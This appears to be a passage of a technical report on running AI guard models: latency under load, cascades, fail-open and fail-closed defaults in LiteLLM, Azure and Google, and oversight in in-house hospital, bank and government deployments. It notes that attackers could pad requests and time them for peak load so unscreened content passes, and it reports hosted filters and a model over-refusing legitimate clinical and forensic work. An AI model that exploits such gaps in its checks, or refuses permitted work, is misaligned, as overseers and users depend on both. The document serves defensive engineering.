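These times come from a stress test with roughly 90 requests waiting or in progress at once. That estimate uses Little's law, by which the average number of requests in a system equals the arrival rate times the average time each one spends there. Few offices would produce that many requests. At quiet times, however, batching can slow a guard slightly. The server in this test waited up to 50 ms for a batch to fill, which could turn a 20 ms check into a 70 ms one.

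The serving software mattered too. Minko and colleagues put the same load on GLiNER2, the general text classifier their guard is based on. When it ran on PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, 13% of requests failed or timed out. None did when it ran on either of two faster programs on the same GPU, and the faster of the two raised the rate from 84 to 123 requests a second. If a guard struggles at busy times, it is probably worth trying different serving software before buying another GPU.

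### Long prompts

Batching helps much less with long texts, because a single document of several thousand tokens can fully occupy a GPU and leaves less memory for other messages.

Long documents also hold up the short messages behind them. For a guard that checks one message at a time, the mean time depends on how much the checks vary in length as well as on their average:

$$\text{mean time}=s+\frac{\lambda\,\overline{s^2}}{2(1-\lambda s)}$$

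Here $s$ is the average service time and $\overline{s^2}$ is the average of the squared service times. Squaring gives long checks a lot of weight. Every row in the next table has an average service time of 50 ms.

| Length of the checks | Mean time at 10 a second | Mean time at 18 a second |
|---|---|---|
| All take 50 ms | 75 ms | 275 ms |
| Random, as in the first example | 100 ms | 500 ms |
| 95% take 30 ms and 5% take 430 ms | 151 ms | 959 ms |

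In the last row, one message in 20 is a long document, and at 18 messages a second the mean time is almost twice that of the first example. If the operator refused long documents, the other messages would take only 46 ms on average, but staff would lose the AI's help with those documents. Giving long documents their own queue would be better, as would using serving software that processes them in chunks and fits short messages in between.

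The guard's own instructions also take time to process. Avinash and colleagues attribute most of the speed differences between Protect, WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 to the length of each guard's prompt template. Shortening the list of categories in the prompt can therefore save time on every check, unless the server can reuse the processed list from earlier checks.

Writing an explanation adds far more time. Protect gives its label first, at a median of 65 ms for text, and finishes its explanation at 653 ms. If the system acts on the label right away, the user avoids most of that wait. But the GPU keeps working on the explanation for almost 600 ms, and other messages may have to share the GPU meanwhile. Protect also has a separate adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for each of its four kinds of harm, so checking a message for all four takes four runs.

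### A production guard at Uber

*Persona Guardrail* has the best measurements of a working guard under rising traffic. It describes a system at Uber that checks whether messages to and from the company's AI agents fall within what each agent is supposed to do. Each call to the guard has a latency budget of 100 ms at the 90th percentile. Uber sets this budget as a fixed fraction of the application's total response time, so that users won't notice the check.

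The guard is Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token. It answers with a single token, "allow" or "block". About 93% of its input is fixed instructions and policy text. The server stores the intermediate results for that text and reuses them, so it processes only about 70 new tokens in a 1,000-token request.

| Requests per second | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
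|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 19 ms | about 57 ms | 77 ms |
| 50 | about 25 ms | about 61 ms | 104 ms |

(*Persona Guardrail* gives the medians and 90th percentiles as ranges across all the loads tested, 19.43 to 25.34 ms and 57.30 to 61.08 ms. The table assumes that the lowest figures belong to the lightest load.)

Response times barely change over a tenfold increase in traffic. The 99th percentile exceeds 100 ms at 30 requests a second, but the 100 ms budget applies to the 90th percentile. The accelerator was less than 65% busy throughout, so the test stopped well short of the load at which queues grow quickly. The measured times also exclude the network and the rest of the application.

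All these figures are for one accelerator, which *Persona Guardrail* doesn't name, so nobody can say how a particular office's card would compare. Memory is easier to estimate. Uber stores the model at 8 bits per parameter, which takes about 36 GB by the first section's rule of thumb. That is too much for a 24 GB card, and for the first section's 48 GB server, where the main model already takes 42 GB.

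A smaller model wouldn't necessarily be faster. In Uber's tests, two ordinary models with 7 and 8 billion parameters had median response times of about 170 ms, compared with 95 ms for the 30-billion-parameter model. The ordinary models use all their parameters for every token, while the larger model uses only some. A 3-billion-parameter model was faster, at 81 ms, but it wrongly blocked between a third and a half of legitimate requests.

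The 95 ms median is also much longer than the 19 to 25 ms in the load test for the same model. Uber says its new serving system cut response times by about 30%, but that would only bring 95 ms down to about 67 ms. The two tests presumably measured different things, such as the whole request in one and only the model call in the other. An office that expects 20 ms from this model may get closer to 95 ms.

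An office's traffic would probably differ from Uber's too. If an office checks a 3,000-token contract against a 1,000-token policy, the server can reuse only its work on the policy, a quarter of the total, and must process 3,000 new tokens, over 40 times as many as in the Uber example. Uber avoids such cases by rejecting prompts over its 4,096-token cap before they reach the accelerator. It reports a false-block rate below 1% in production, which evidently excludes most of the 2.1% of prompts that the cap rejects. If nearly all of those were harmless, including them would raise the rate to around 3%.

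Uber also tried commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they didn't consistently meet the 100 ms budget because of the time spent on the network and the providers' servers. For fast checks, a local guard can be the better choice even for a company that can send its data to outside providers.

### Cascades

A cascade runs a low-compute check on every message and passes only the uncertain ones to a model that needs more compute. This reduces the load on the second model, which can shorten its queue a lot. OpenAI's two-stage system works on a similar principle.

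Minko and colleagues tested a cascade in which GLiNER Guard handles the cases it classifies with high confidence and YuFeng-XGuard handles the rest. The table shows F1 on the prompts in a multilingual test set. The last column applies the earlier queue formula to YuFeng-XGuard, assuming 18 messages a second enter the cascade.

| Share sent to YuFeng-XGuard | F1 on prompts | Mean time at YuFeng-XGuard |
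|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | – |
| 43% | 77.4% | 82 ms |
| 62% | 81.1% | 113 ms |
| All | 85.8% | 500 ms |

Sending 62% of the messages on to the larger guard lowers F1 by 4.7 points and reduces the time spent there by more than three-quarters. This is worthwhile when the server is near its limit, but not when it has capacity to spare. The time saving also depends on the small guard having its own hardware, because guards that share a GPU slow each other down. The share of uncertain messages can also rise without warning, for instance when a news event prompts many people to ask about an unfamiliar subject.

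Chen built a cascade for Chinese questions about law and compliance, where legitimate questions often contain alarming words. For example, someone might ask whether posting radical slogans on a foreign website is a crime. The first stage runs on an ordinary Intel Xeon processor and classifies messages by their word statistics. If its confidence is below a threshold, the message goes to a 322-million-parameter encoder on an Ascend 910C with 64 GB of memory.

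The next table shows Chen's results on 635 items at different thresholds. The miss rates follow from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates.

| Confidence threshold | Share sent to the Ascend chip | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (processor only) | 0% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 0.70 | 8.3% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 33.7% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| 0.90 | 61.3% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| 1.00 (everything) | 100% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

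Chen chose a threshold of 0.70 for the live version. At that threshold, the cascade labels only one more of these items correctly than the processor does alone, whereas at 0.80 it removes all six false alarms. In the live test, the cascade labelled 129 of 130 messages correctly and raised no false alarms. But only 48 of those messages were harmless, so a true false-alarm rate of 2.5% would produce about one false alarm on average, and seeing none would not be surprising.

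The live cascade took 41.6 ms on average:

$$38.9+0.054\times(28.8+21.8)\approx 41.6\text{ ms}$$

Every message spends 38.9 ms at the first stage. The 5.4% that go further spend another 28.8 ms being transferred to the accelerator and 21.8 ms in the encoder. Sending every message straight to the accelerator would take about 51 ms, including the transfer. Chen gives only 21.8 ms for this direct route because that figure leaves out the transfer, which makes the cascade look slower than having no cascade. Whether the cascade saves any time therefore depends on how quickly the site could get messages to its accelerator.

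Capacity is a bigger problem, because the first stage handles only about 26 messages a second on the processor, while the encoder alone could handle about 46. The stage that was supposed to need little computation therefore limits the whole system unless the operator runs several copies of it. With 20 messages arriving per second, the earlier queue model gives a mean time of 175 ms at the first stage, compared with 39 ms at the encoder if every message went there directly. Real waits would be shorter because these service times vary less than the model assumes, but they would still be longer at the first stage.

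A cascade also depends on the first stage's uncertainty estimates, which are less reliable when traffic differs from the training data. On 2,100 general Chinese safety questions, the first-stage classifier was right 53% of the time and flagged 38% of the safe ones. The encoder was right 65% of the time after extra training meant to help with such questions. Both scored below the 67% that labelling every question safe would have achieved.

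A guard can also run inside the main model, which avoids a separate queue. *PGuard* (2026) describes one that monitors the main model's internal states as it generates text. With eight simultaneous requests, a realistic load for a small office, the guard reduced the number of tokens generated per second on L20Z GPUs by at most 2.3%. Its parameters took up less than half a gigabyte per GPU. But Chen points out that guards of this general type work only with the model they were built for and can't screen a message before that model has processed it.

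### Accuracy when traffic rises

None of these studies measured how accuracy changes as traffic rises. Uber recorded only response times in its load test and measured accuracy separately. Minko and colleagues counted failed requests under load but did not score the labels. Chen scored labels and recorded times in the same live test, but deliberately sent messages without a queue.

Heavy traffic shouldn't change a guard's labels much, but it makes some of them arrive too late to use. If the software then lets the content through, recall falls in proportion:

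$$\text{effective recall}=\text{recall}\times(1-\text{share of checks that finish late})$$

The guard in the first example has a recall of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a limit of one second per check. At 18 messages a second, 13.5% of checks are late. If the software lets late content through, effective recall drops to 69% at that rate and 51% at 19 messages a second. If the software blocks late content instead, recall rises, but the share of harmless messages blocked goes from 5% to 18% at 18 messages a second and 40% at 19.

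These estimates assume that the guard keeps working on checks that have timed out. If it abandons them, the queue gets shorter and fewer of the other checks are late. The formula also treats lateness as random, but checks on long documents are more likely to be late. If late content passes unscreened, an attacker could try to evade the guard by padding a harmful request with filler and sending it at the busiest time of day.

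An operator can measure how a guard performs at busy times by sending it labelled messages at increasing rates. The test should include the usual share of long documents and run with the main model working on the same machine. If a check exceeds the time limit, the operator should score what the software then does with the message, counting a miss if it lets harmful content through and a false alarm if it blocks harmless content.

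## When the safety check does not finish: Azure and LiteLLM

When a guard misses its time limit, the software around it can let the message through unscreened (failing open) or refuse it (failing closed). The default varies between products. Microsoft's content filter for OpenAI models on Azure fails open. LiteLLM, which an organisation can run on its own servers to connect applications with models and guards, fails closed in its general-purpose guard interface, but some of the commercial guards it supports fail open. Failing open at a busy time can reduce the share of harmful messages a guard catches from 84% to 73%. Failing closed can block more than one in eight harmless requests.

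### One request through LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a gateway that forwards requests from applications to a model. Suppose a clinic has connected its own guard through the interface described in LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API*. When a nurse asks a question, LiteLLM sends the text to the guard before calling the main model. The guard can reply by blocking the request, allowing it, or allowing it with changes, such as removing a patient's name.

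If no reply arrives within the time limit (5 seconds in LiteLLM's example), LiteLLM gives up on that attempt. It sends the check again only if the operator has turned on retries. After the last attempt fails, the result depends on two settings. `unreachable_fallback` applies when LiteLLM cannot reach the guard or gets no answer in time. `fail_on_error` applies to any error, including a reply that LiteLLM cannot read.

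| What happens | Default settings | `unreachable_fallback` set to open | `fail_on_error` turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard replies "block" | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| The guard is unreachable or too slow | Blocked | Passed | Passed |
| The guard sends an unreadable reply | Blocked | Blocked | Passed |

These settings work only for errors that LiteLLM detects. The operator needs a small program to translate the guard's label into one of the three replies LiteLLM accepts. If the program replies "let through" whenever it can't read the label, LiteLLM receives a valid answer and neither setting applies.

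One check in LiteLLM's own sample program has this flaw. It searches tool calls (an AI agent's instructions to other software) for suspicious file paths, but if it can't parse a call, it lets it through unsearched. The sample is only an illustration, but people often copy such code.

### Commercial guards with their own defaults

LiteLLM also has ready-made connections to commercial guards, including Cygnal, from the AI security company Gray Swan. According to LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, Cygnal has 30 seconds to respond by default, and if it doesn't, LiteLLM lets the message through. LiteLLM does the same if Cygnal's score is missing or impossible. In the recommended setup, Cygnal checks both the prompt and the answer, so during an outage a user could wait a minute and then receive an unscreened answer.

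The connection to Palo Alto Networks' guard, described in LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS*, has a 10-second limit and blocks messages by default if the check fails. An operator can set it to let messages through instead, but only for faults that are likely to be temporary, such as timeouts, lost connections and rate limits. It still blocks all messages if the access key is invalid. This is sensible because someone has to replace an invalid key, and if messages still went through, the guard could be off for months before anyone noticed.

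Fiddler, a company whose guard looks for personal data and passwords, uses LiteLLM's generic interface. Fiddler's *LiteLLM Guardrails* describes two defaults. If LiteLLM can't reach Fiddler's service, it blocks the request. If it reaches the service but one of the detectors crashes or times out, Fiddler replies that the message can pass, and LiteLLM can't distinguish this reply from one for a message that passed the check. Fiddler says it keeps this second default for backward compatibility, and recommends the setting that blocks the message instead for security-sensitive use.

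With these defaults, a message sent to a slow detector may be blocked or may pass, depending on which program times out first. Fiddler's limit is 12 seconds. If LiteLLM's limit is 5 seconds, LiteLLM times out first and blocks the message, but if it is 20 seconds, Fiddler times out first and the message passes. Fiddler also scans only the first 50,000 characters of a request by default, and the rest passes unscanned unless the operator has chosen the closed setting.

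An organisation that can't send data outside can't use Gray Swan's or Palo Alto's servers. But it would probably connect its own guard through the generic interface, as Fiddler does, and could easily have the same two-layer problem.

### Azure and Google also fail open

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a system that runs prompts and answers through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If this system is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering". The response has the usual success code, with an error note in the `content_filter_results` field. This behaviour dates back to at least October 2024, when Microsoft's *Content filtering* described it.

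To fail closed, a customer's application has to check for the note and withhold the answer if the note is there. Microsoft lists checking for the note among its best practices. An application that checks only the success code would show the unscreened answer. The 2024 page also names the field `content_filter_result`, without the final "s", so code written from that page could check the wrong field. Neither page gives a time limit or a failure rate, which a customer would need to work out how much harmful content gets past the filter.

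Google's filter, Model Armor, behaves similarly on Google's own platform. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips the filter and continues if the filter isn't available in the region, is temporarily unreachable, or has an internal error. Google acknowledges that this can expose unscreened prompts and responses. When an organisation calls Model Armor through LiteLLM instead, LiteLLM by default blocks a request if the filter can't scan an attached file.

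So moving to a large provider doesn't remove the problem. Microsoft does monitor Azure for abuse separately from the filter, which gives it another chance to notice an unfiltered exchange. A local operator would have to build that second layer itself.

### The cost of each setting

Take the previous section's example guard at 18 messages a second, when 13.5% of checks miss a one-second limit. If its recall is 84%, like Qwen3Guard's in the 14-guard benchmark, failing open lowers its effective recall to:

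$$0.84\times(1-0.135)\approx 0.73$$

At that rate, 64,800 messages arrive in an hour. If 1% are harmful, the results are as follows.

| In one busy hour | Every check finishes | Fail open | Fail closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages let through | 104 | 177 | 90 |
| Harmless messages refused for lateness | 0 | 0 | 8,661 |

Failing open increases the number of missed harmful messages by 70%. Failing closed refuses 13.5% of all requests, regardless of content. Compared with failing open, it stops 87 more harmful messages but refuses 99 harmless ones for each of them. This matches the ratio of harmless to harmful messages in the traffic because, in this model, lateness does not depend on content. Failing closed is therefore worthwhile only if letting a harmful message through is at least 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

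This seems unlikely for a tool that helps lawyers draft letters but plausible for a mental-health chatbot, where a refusal can also do harm. Someone who has just mentioned suicide shouldn't receive an error message, so a clinic that fails closed should replace the error with a fixed reply that includes crisis contacts.

Failing closed blocks more exchanges when the guard checks both prompts and answers. If each check has a 13.5% chance of being late, about 25% of exchanges fail. If the check on the answer is late, LiteLLM discards an answer that the main model has already finished.

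The easiest fix is to raise the time limit. In this example, a two-second limit cuts the share of late checks from 13.5% to 1.8%, and a five-second limit cuts it to less than 0.01%. The average response time would still be about half a second, so most users wouldn't notice.

A longer limit helps only while the guard can keep up with the average traffic. If 25 messages arrive every second, the queue grows by five a second, and the wait exceeds a five-second limit after 20 seconds and a 30-second limit after two minutes. After that, a guard that works through its queue in order finishes every check too late, so its effective recall is zero even though it is running at full speed. A guard that drops expired checks could still finish up to 20 of every 25 in time, for an effective recall of at most 67%. An operator should therefore find out whether the guard's serving software drops expired checks.

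### Retries

LiteLLM's retries are off by default, and an operator can allow up to five. Each attempt uses a new connection and gets the full time limit again:

$$\text{worst-case delay}=\text{timeout}\times(\text{retries}+1)$$

With a five-second timeout, the wait can last up to 10 seconds with one retry and up to 30 with five. If the last attempt also fails, LiteLLM applies the same two settings.

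Retries work well against random faults, such as a network device closing an idle connection. If each attempt had an independent 13.5% chance of such a fault, one retry would reduce failures to 1.8% of checks. Retries work badly when the guard is slow because it has too many messages to check. The retry joins the back of the queue, while the guard may still be processing the original check. At 18 messages a second, retrying 13.5% of them brings the load to 20.4 checks a second, more than the guard can handle.

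The extra load then makes more checks late, which causes more retries. If $\lambda$ is the number of new messages a second and $L$ is the total number of checks including one retry each for late ones, the queue model from the previous section gives:

$$L=\lambda\left(1+e^{-(20-L)}\right)$$

At 15 messages a second, retries add only about 0.1 checks a second. Above about 16, the equation has no solution, so the queue keeps growing. Retries therefore reduce the guard's capacity by almost a fifth. The equation assumes a one-second limit and a guard that doesn't drop expired checks, so the threshold will differ in other setups, but the same feedback can happen on any overloaded guard.

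LiteLLM avoids part of this problem by never retrying after a refused connection or an HTTP error such as 503, the code for an unavailable service. A local operator can therefore have the guard return a 503 immediately when its queue is full. LiteLLM would then block or pass the message at once, without making the user wait for several attempts to time out.

### The case for each setting

LiteLLM's developers argue that a guard is usually a security control, so the default should be to block. They advise operators to turn off `fail_on_error` only if availability matters more than security. Splunk's *What Is a Guardrail in AI?* recommends that safety-critical guards fail closed, but allows checks on tone or formatting to fail open. Authgear's *OWASP Top 10 2025* reports that OWASP included fail-open behaviour in a new category in the release candidate of its 2025 list of major software security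 risks.

The internet company Cloudflare argues for failing open after an outage of its own. On 18 November 2025, its network had serious trouble delivering traffic for about two hours and ten minutes. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the problem to a change in a database's permissions, which led to a faulty configuration file for a machine-learning classifier that identifies bots. When the classifier failed, traffic to customers' websites stopped. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) concludes that the network should not have dropped traffic by default. Under its new procedures, the classifier falls back on its last working configuration and, if there is none, lets traffic pass. Cloudflare calls this "a much better outcome than downtime".

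The comparison with guards is limited because a bot that reaches a website usually does less damage than a harmful answer that reaches a patient, and because the classifier failed due to a bad file, not heavy traffic. But a fallback would also work well for guards. If a new version of a guard or its policy fails to load, the software can keep using the old one, so the operator doesn't have to choose between failing open and failing closed.

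An engineer's blog post, *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (tianpan.co, 2026), recommends deciding whether to fail open or closed separately for each use, since a brainstorming chat and an agent that handles payments carry different risks. It also notes that a fail-closed system works only when both the guard and the main model are working. If each is available 99% of the time and they fail independently, users have a working service only about 98% of the time.

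The post lists deliberate attacks as another drawback of failing closed. It cites research in which adding about 30 characters to requests made Llama Guard 3 flag more than 97% of them. But Llama Guard 3 returned a valid verdict in those cases, so failing open would not have helped. An attack that overloads the guard is more relevant, because it would shut down a fail-closed system and turn off screening in a fail-open one.

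A third option in the post is to give late messages a simpler check, such as a text search or a smaller classifier. If a small classifier with a recall of 60% handled the 13.5% of checks that the example guard didn't finish, overall recall would be about 81%, compared with 73% without the fallback and 84% if the guard finished every check. The small classifier should run on an ordinary processor or another machine so that it doesn't wait for the same overloaded GPU.

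### Finding the messages that nobody screened

There appears to be no public account of a named organisation whose AI guard failed open and let harmful content through. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the service seems to work normally when a guard fails open, whereas users complain within minutes when one fails closed. Even the public evidence on guards failing closed is thin. The tianpan.co post describes outages of about 40 minutes in which a timed-out guard caused every request to fail while the main model was healthy. It doesn't name the companies or link to any reports.

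The evidence that an unscreened message leaves behind depends on the software.

| System | Default when a check fails | Sign that a message passed unscreened |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | Passes | Error note in the response |
| LiteLLM, generic interface | Blocks | Critical-level log entry with the call's ID |
| Gray Swan, through LiteLLM | Passes | `guardrail_failed_to_respond` in LiteLLM's log |
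| Palo Alto, through LiteLLM | Blocks | Response header ending in `:unscanned` |
| Fiddler, through LiteLLM | Blocks if unreachable, passes if a detector fails | Entry in Fiddler's log; LiteLLM sees a normal reply |

Counting blocked messages will not reveal skipped checks. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* notes that, with Google's filter, a successful response without a block signal doesn't prove that any screening took place. Operators should count skipped checks separately and set an alert for them. LiteLLM also logs each retry as a warning, so a sudden rise in retries can show that the guard is falling behind before messages start to pass unscreened.

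If the organisation keeps the messages that passed unscreened, it can run the guard on them later. The example guard could screen the 8,748 late messages from the busy hour in about seven minutes once traffic had dropped. Late screening cannot protect a user who has already read a harmful answer, but it lets staff follow up and shows the organisation how much harmful content got through.

The settings are easy to test before the system goes live. The operator can switch the guard off, send a message that it normally blocks, and check whether the message gets through. The operator should then repeat the test with the guard deliberately slowed, and again with the guard returning nonsense. A setup like Fiddler's default would pass the first test and could fail the other two.

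## Hospitals, banks and governments that keep AI in-house: what happens to oversight

An organisation that runs AI in-house needs a guard model and its own reviewers to replace the provider's abuse monitoring. Two German university hospitals have described their in-house systems in detail, but disclose neither a guard model nor reviewers. Losing the provider's monitoring matters less because some customers with confidential data can have human review switched off even on hosted systems, which reduces what the provider sees. No study appears to have examined whether local systems miss more incidents than hosted ones.

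### Why they keep AI in-house

The most common reason for keeping AI in-house is confidentiality. Services such as ChatGPT require sending text outside the hospital's network, which hospitals in many countries don't allow for clinical data, according to *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026). The group built the in-house system at University Hospital Bonn.

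Rules that require data to stay in a country or region are a weaker reason to buy hardware, because large providers let customers choose where their data is processed. According to Microsoft Tech Community, the employees who review flagged text from Azure OpenAI resources in the European Economic Area are also located there. But the arrangement can differ between models on the same platform. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, Anthropic manages the infrastructure that runs its Claude models in Microsoft's Foundry.

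Some organisations have networks with no outside connection. Asia Business Daily's *"Compare with Past Policies" on Tablets from Anywhere* reports that the Bank of Korea's security requirements had kept it from using commercial generative AI. Others worry about depending on a few suppliers. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan writes that three providers account for about 88% of US companies' production use of AI through APIs (connections that let software call a hosted model). Kostanyan recommends open-weight AI, and he has an interest in its adoption because he works for Reflection, the company behind the Iris guard.

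A hosted filter can also block legitimate work. In *Azure OpenAI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Müller (2025) complained that the self-harm filter was blocking notes dictated by psychologists and psychiatrists, including phrases they have to record, such as "suicidal thoughts considered / denied" and "no self-injury intentions". Müller's company was already using Microsoft's Swiss data centre, had relaxed the filters as far as it could and had asked for an exception. This is one user's report, and the thread doesn't include the outcome.

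A Microsoft moderator replied that the filter can't reliably tell a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent, and that customers can't remove self-harm protection from general-purpose endpoints. Microsoft can grant narrow exceptions to customers who document their safeguards, such as clinician logins, audit logs and patient consent. In the meantime, the moderator suggested that clinicians review each transcript and send the model only redacted or approved parts. That would reduce blocking, but redacting the suicide assessment would leave a psychiatric note of little use.

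Smaller companies may be unable to get an exception. Bell (2026) reported in *Azure OpenAI API* that Microsoft refused his start-up's request for modified guardrails because the start-up was not a "managed" customer, and that Microsoft was not accepting applications for that status.

A clinic with its own guard could delete the self-harm category or use a guard built around clinical judgment, such as Sword Health's MindGuard. The main model might still refuse, but the clinic could replace that too. Security teams face a similar problem. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, investigated a break-in by an unreleased OpenAI model in July 2026. Its usual hosted model refused to help with the forensic analysis, so staff switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, which delayed their response.

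### Four deployments

The table covers two hospitals, a central bank and a government. Of the four, only Singapore's government has a publicly described guard, and its system is only partly in-house because its agencies use commercial models.

| Organisation | Main model | Hardware | Guard | Who reviews its flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University Hospital Bonn | DeepSeek-R1 (671B) in the pilot | Eight A100 GPUs, 80 GB each | None disclosed | – |
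| University Medicine Magdeburg | Llama 3.2-Vision (90B) | One H100 GPU, 80 GB | None disclosed | – |
| Bank of Korea | Naver's HyperCLOVA X | In the bank's data centre, type not disclosed | None disclosed | – |
| Singapore government | Commercial models through an API | Not disclosed | Sentinel, which includes LionGuard | Not disclosed |

In Bonn, 22 radiologists tested the system for a week in July 2025, and the hospital now offers it to more than 10,000 employees. Nowak and colleagues focused on preventing patient data leaks. The AI software has no route to the internet, a firewall blocks outgoing traffic, and a monitor shuts the software down if a forbidden connection becomes possible. The monitor detected no breach during the pilot, but it doesn't check users' questions or the model's answers.

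The hardware probably doesn't explain why there was no guard. By the first section's rule of thumb, DeepSeek-R1 needs about 403 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and the server has 640 GB. The cache would use some of the remaining memory, but an 8-billion-parameter guard needs only 19 GB at 16 bits. Traffic was also light, with 40 requests in the busiest hour. If 10,000 employees used the system as heavily as the 22 radiologists did in that hour, it would get about five requests a second. Checking both prompts and answers would mean ten checks a second, and the example guard from the section on busy times could handle each in 100 ms on average.

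But a guard would not have caught the most serious problem in the pilot. Of the 16 radiologists who had the model draft conclusions from a report's findings, three reported at least one critical error, meaning an invention, omission or false statement that could harm a patient if uncorrected. Neither a typical guard nor Azure's standard filter would be likely to flag a fluent report that leaves out a tumour. The hospital relies on radiologists to catch such errors, and the pilot counted only the ones they noticed.

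The Magdeburg hospital launched its system in March 2025. Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, surveyed the system's 322 registered users and received 91 complete responses. Twelve respondents complained of invented answers, such as references that don't exist. Some of the health care staff used the system for decision support, where an invented answer could do serious harm. The survey asked about satisfaction, uses and time saved, so it offers no evidence about misuse.

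Grünig and colleagues estimate that their system costs €150 per million tokens, about ten times as much as a public cloud service. They seem to assume that the server generates one answer at a time. At 25.3 tokens a second for 12 hours each working day, it would generate about 550 million tokens in two years, for a total cost of around €82,000. Processing several requests at once would lower the cost per token considerably. A hospital that pays this much for privacy may still find it hard to justify a second GPU for a guard model.

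The Bank of Korea launched its system, BOKI, in January 2026. The Korea Times (2026) reports that the bank spent 18 months developing it with the Korean technology company Naver and prepared more than 1.4 million documents for it. The Star's *BoK becomes first central bank to use in-house AI* (2026) lists control over sensitive financial data among the bank's reasons for keeping the system in-house. The bank separately plans to analyse user behaviour and unusual signals across its network in real time. This general security measure might reveal an employee copying far more documents than usual, but it would not check the AI's answers.

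Singapore's technology agency, GovTech, has published much more about its guard. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained for Singapore's mix of English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. An embedding model first turns the text into a list of 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. A network with 850,000 parameters then uses those numbers to score the text for six kinds of harm and for whether it is unsafe overall. The network takes up 3.2 MB and can be retrained in under two minutes on an ordinary processor.

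LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 88.1% on comments in Singlish, Singapore's local form of English. Amazon's filter came second with 69.6%, and Llama Guard 4 scored 60.6%. Llama Guard 4 did better in Tamil, scoring 73.0% to LionGuard 2's 66.6%. LionGuard's team helped build this benchmark and matched all the guards' labels to its own six categories, which probably favoured LionGuard. But the Singlish result fits the earlier finding that a small guard trained on an organisation's own kind of text can beat a larger general one.

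LionGuard 2 is not fully local because its embedding model is available only as a hosted service from OpenAI. When the team tried three open embedding models instead, F1 on Singlish fell to between 45% and 61%. A retrained Llama Guard 3 did much better, scoring 89.8% on Singlish in an early experiment, compared with 85.8% for the version with OpenAI's embeddings. Training it took 16 hours on an A100. An agency that can't send text outside could get similar accuracy from this much larger guard. GovTech Singapore also offers a "lite" version of LionGuard 2 with a small open embedding model from Google, which an agency should test on its own messages first.

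LionGuard is part of Sentinel, an internal service with adjustable thresholds. GovTech Singapore says Sentinel works with any language model. According to GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*, agencies can use approved commercial models with Sentinel already built in. The government therefore chooses its own guard and thresholds without having to run the main model.

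### What provider-side monitoring does

Microsoft monitors Azure OpenAI with classifiers that label prompts and answers, and with other software that looks for patterns in each customer's use, such as how often harmful content appears and how severe it is. Authorised employees may then read the flagged text and confirm or correct the labels. If they confirm enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft can suspend or end access if the abuse is severe or continues.

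Looking for patterns can reveal misuse that a guard mostly misses. Suppose an employee disguises harmful requests so well that a guard flags only 30% of them, and sends 20 in a day. A colleague sends 20 harmless messages, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the system alerts a reviewer whenever someone gets at least six flags in a day, the chance of an alert is:

$$P(\text{alert})=1-\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{20}{k}p^k(1-p)^{20-k}$$

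With $p=0.30$ this is 58%, and with $p=0.05$ it is about 0.03%. The rule would catch the first employee on most days and wrongly flag about three in 10,000 others. In practice, false alarms would be less evenly spread across employees. For example, a psychiatrist who writes about suicide all day could trigger the alert every afternoon.

A hospital could do this calculation without an outside provider, since it has the same information about its own staff and can count flags per account itself. But it can't see other organisations' traffic. If someone finds a way past a filter and uses it against 50 companies, a provider can spot the method at one of them and update the filter for all. A local operator has to discover the problem alone or wait for the guard's maker to release a new version.

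An AI provider also can't suspend an organisation that runs its models locally. This matters little when one employee misbehaves, because the organisation can disable that person's account. In Bonn, for example, only members of a staff group that the hospital controls have access. It matters much more when the organisation itself is responsible, or when the administrators who run the guard misuse the AI. Bianco writes that state-sponsored hackers moved to self-hosted models after providers banned them. Hospitals and banks are not in that position, but the example shows that suspension is a real obstacle for some users and that local hosting removes it.

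Provider-side monitoring, however, isn't designed to enforce a hospital's own rules. Microsoft looks for breaches of its code of conduct and product terms. If a nurse asks for a summary of a colleague's medical record, the request contains nothing violent or abusive, and Microsoft can't know that the nurse isn't treating that colleague. The hospital can check the request against its list of patients and staff.

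### What a local operator can do instead

An organisation that runs its own system can keep a record of every prompt, answer and guard verdict, including the messages that passed unscreened because the guard failed open. It can set the guard's thresholds for each use and assign reviewers who have the clearance and training to read the text. A hospital's own psychiatrist is better placed than a cloud company's employee to judge whether a note describes a patient's history or a present danger.

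An organisation that runs its own guard can also keep the same version for as long as it likes, so its test results stay valid. Singapore's LionGuard, by contrast, relies on an OpenAI embedding model, and Tan and colleagues warn that they may have to retrain and retest the guard if OpenAI changes that model. The drawback of a fixed version is that nobody outside will update it as slang and attack methods change, so someone at the organisation has to be responsible for keeping it current.

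These options strengthen oversight only if the organisation uses them, and privacy rules can limit their use even when data never leaves the building. Bonn's data protection officer required the hospital to delete chats after at most 30 days. Its works council, which represents employees, agreed to the system on condition that the hospital not collect usage statistics to monitor staff. Counting flags per account might well break that agreement. The hospital could count flags without names and identify someone only after a serious alert, but it would have to negotiate this with the works council first.

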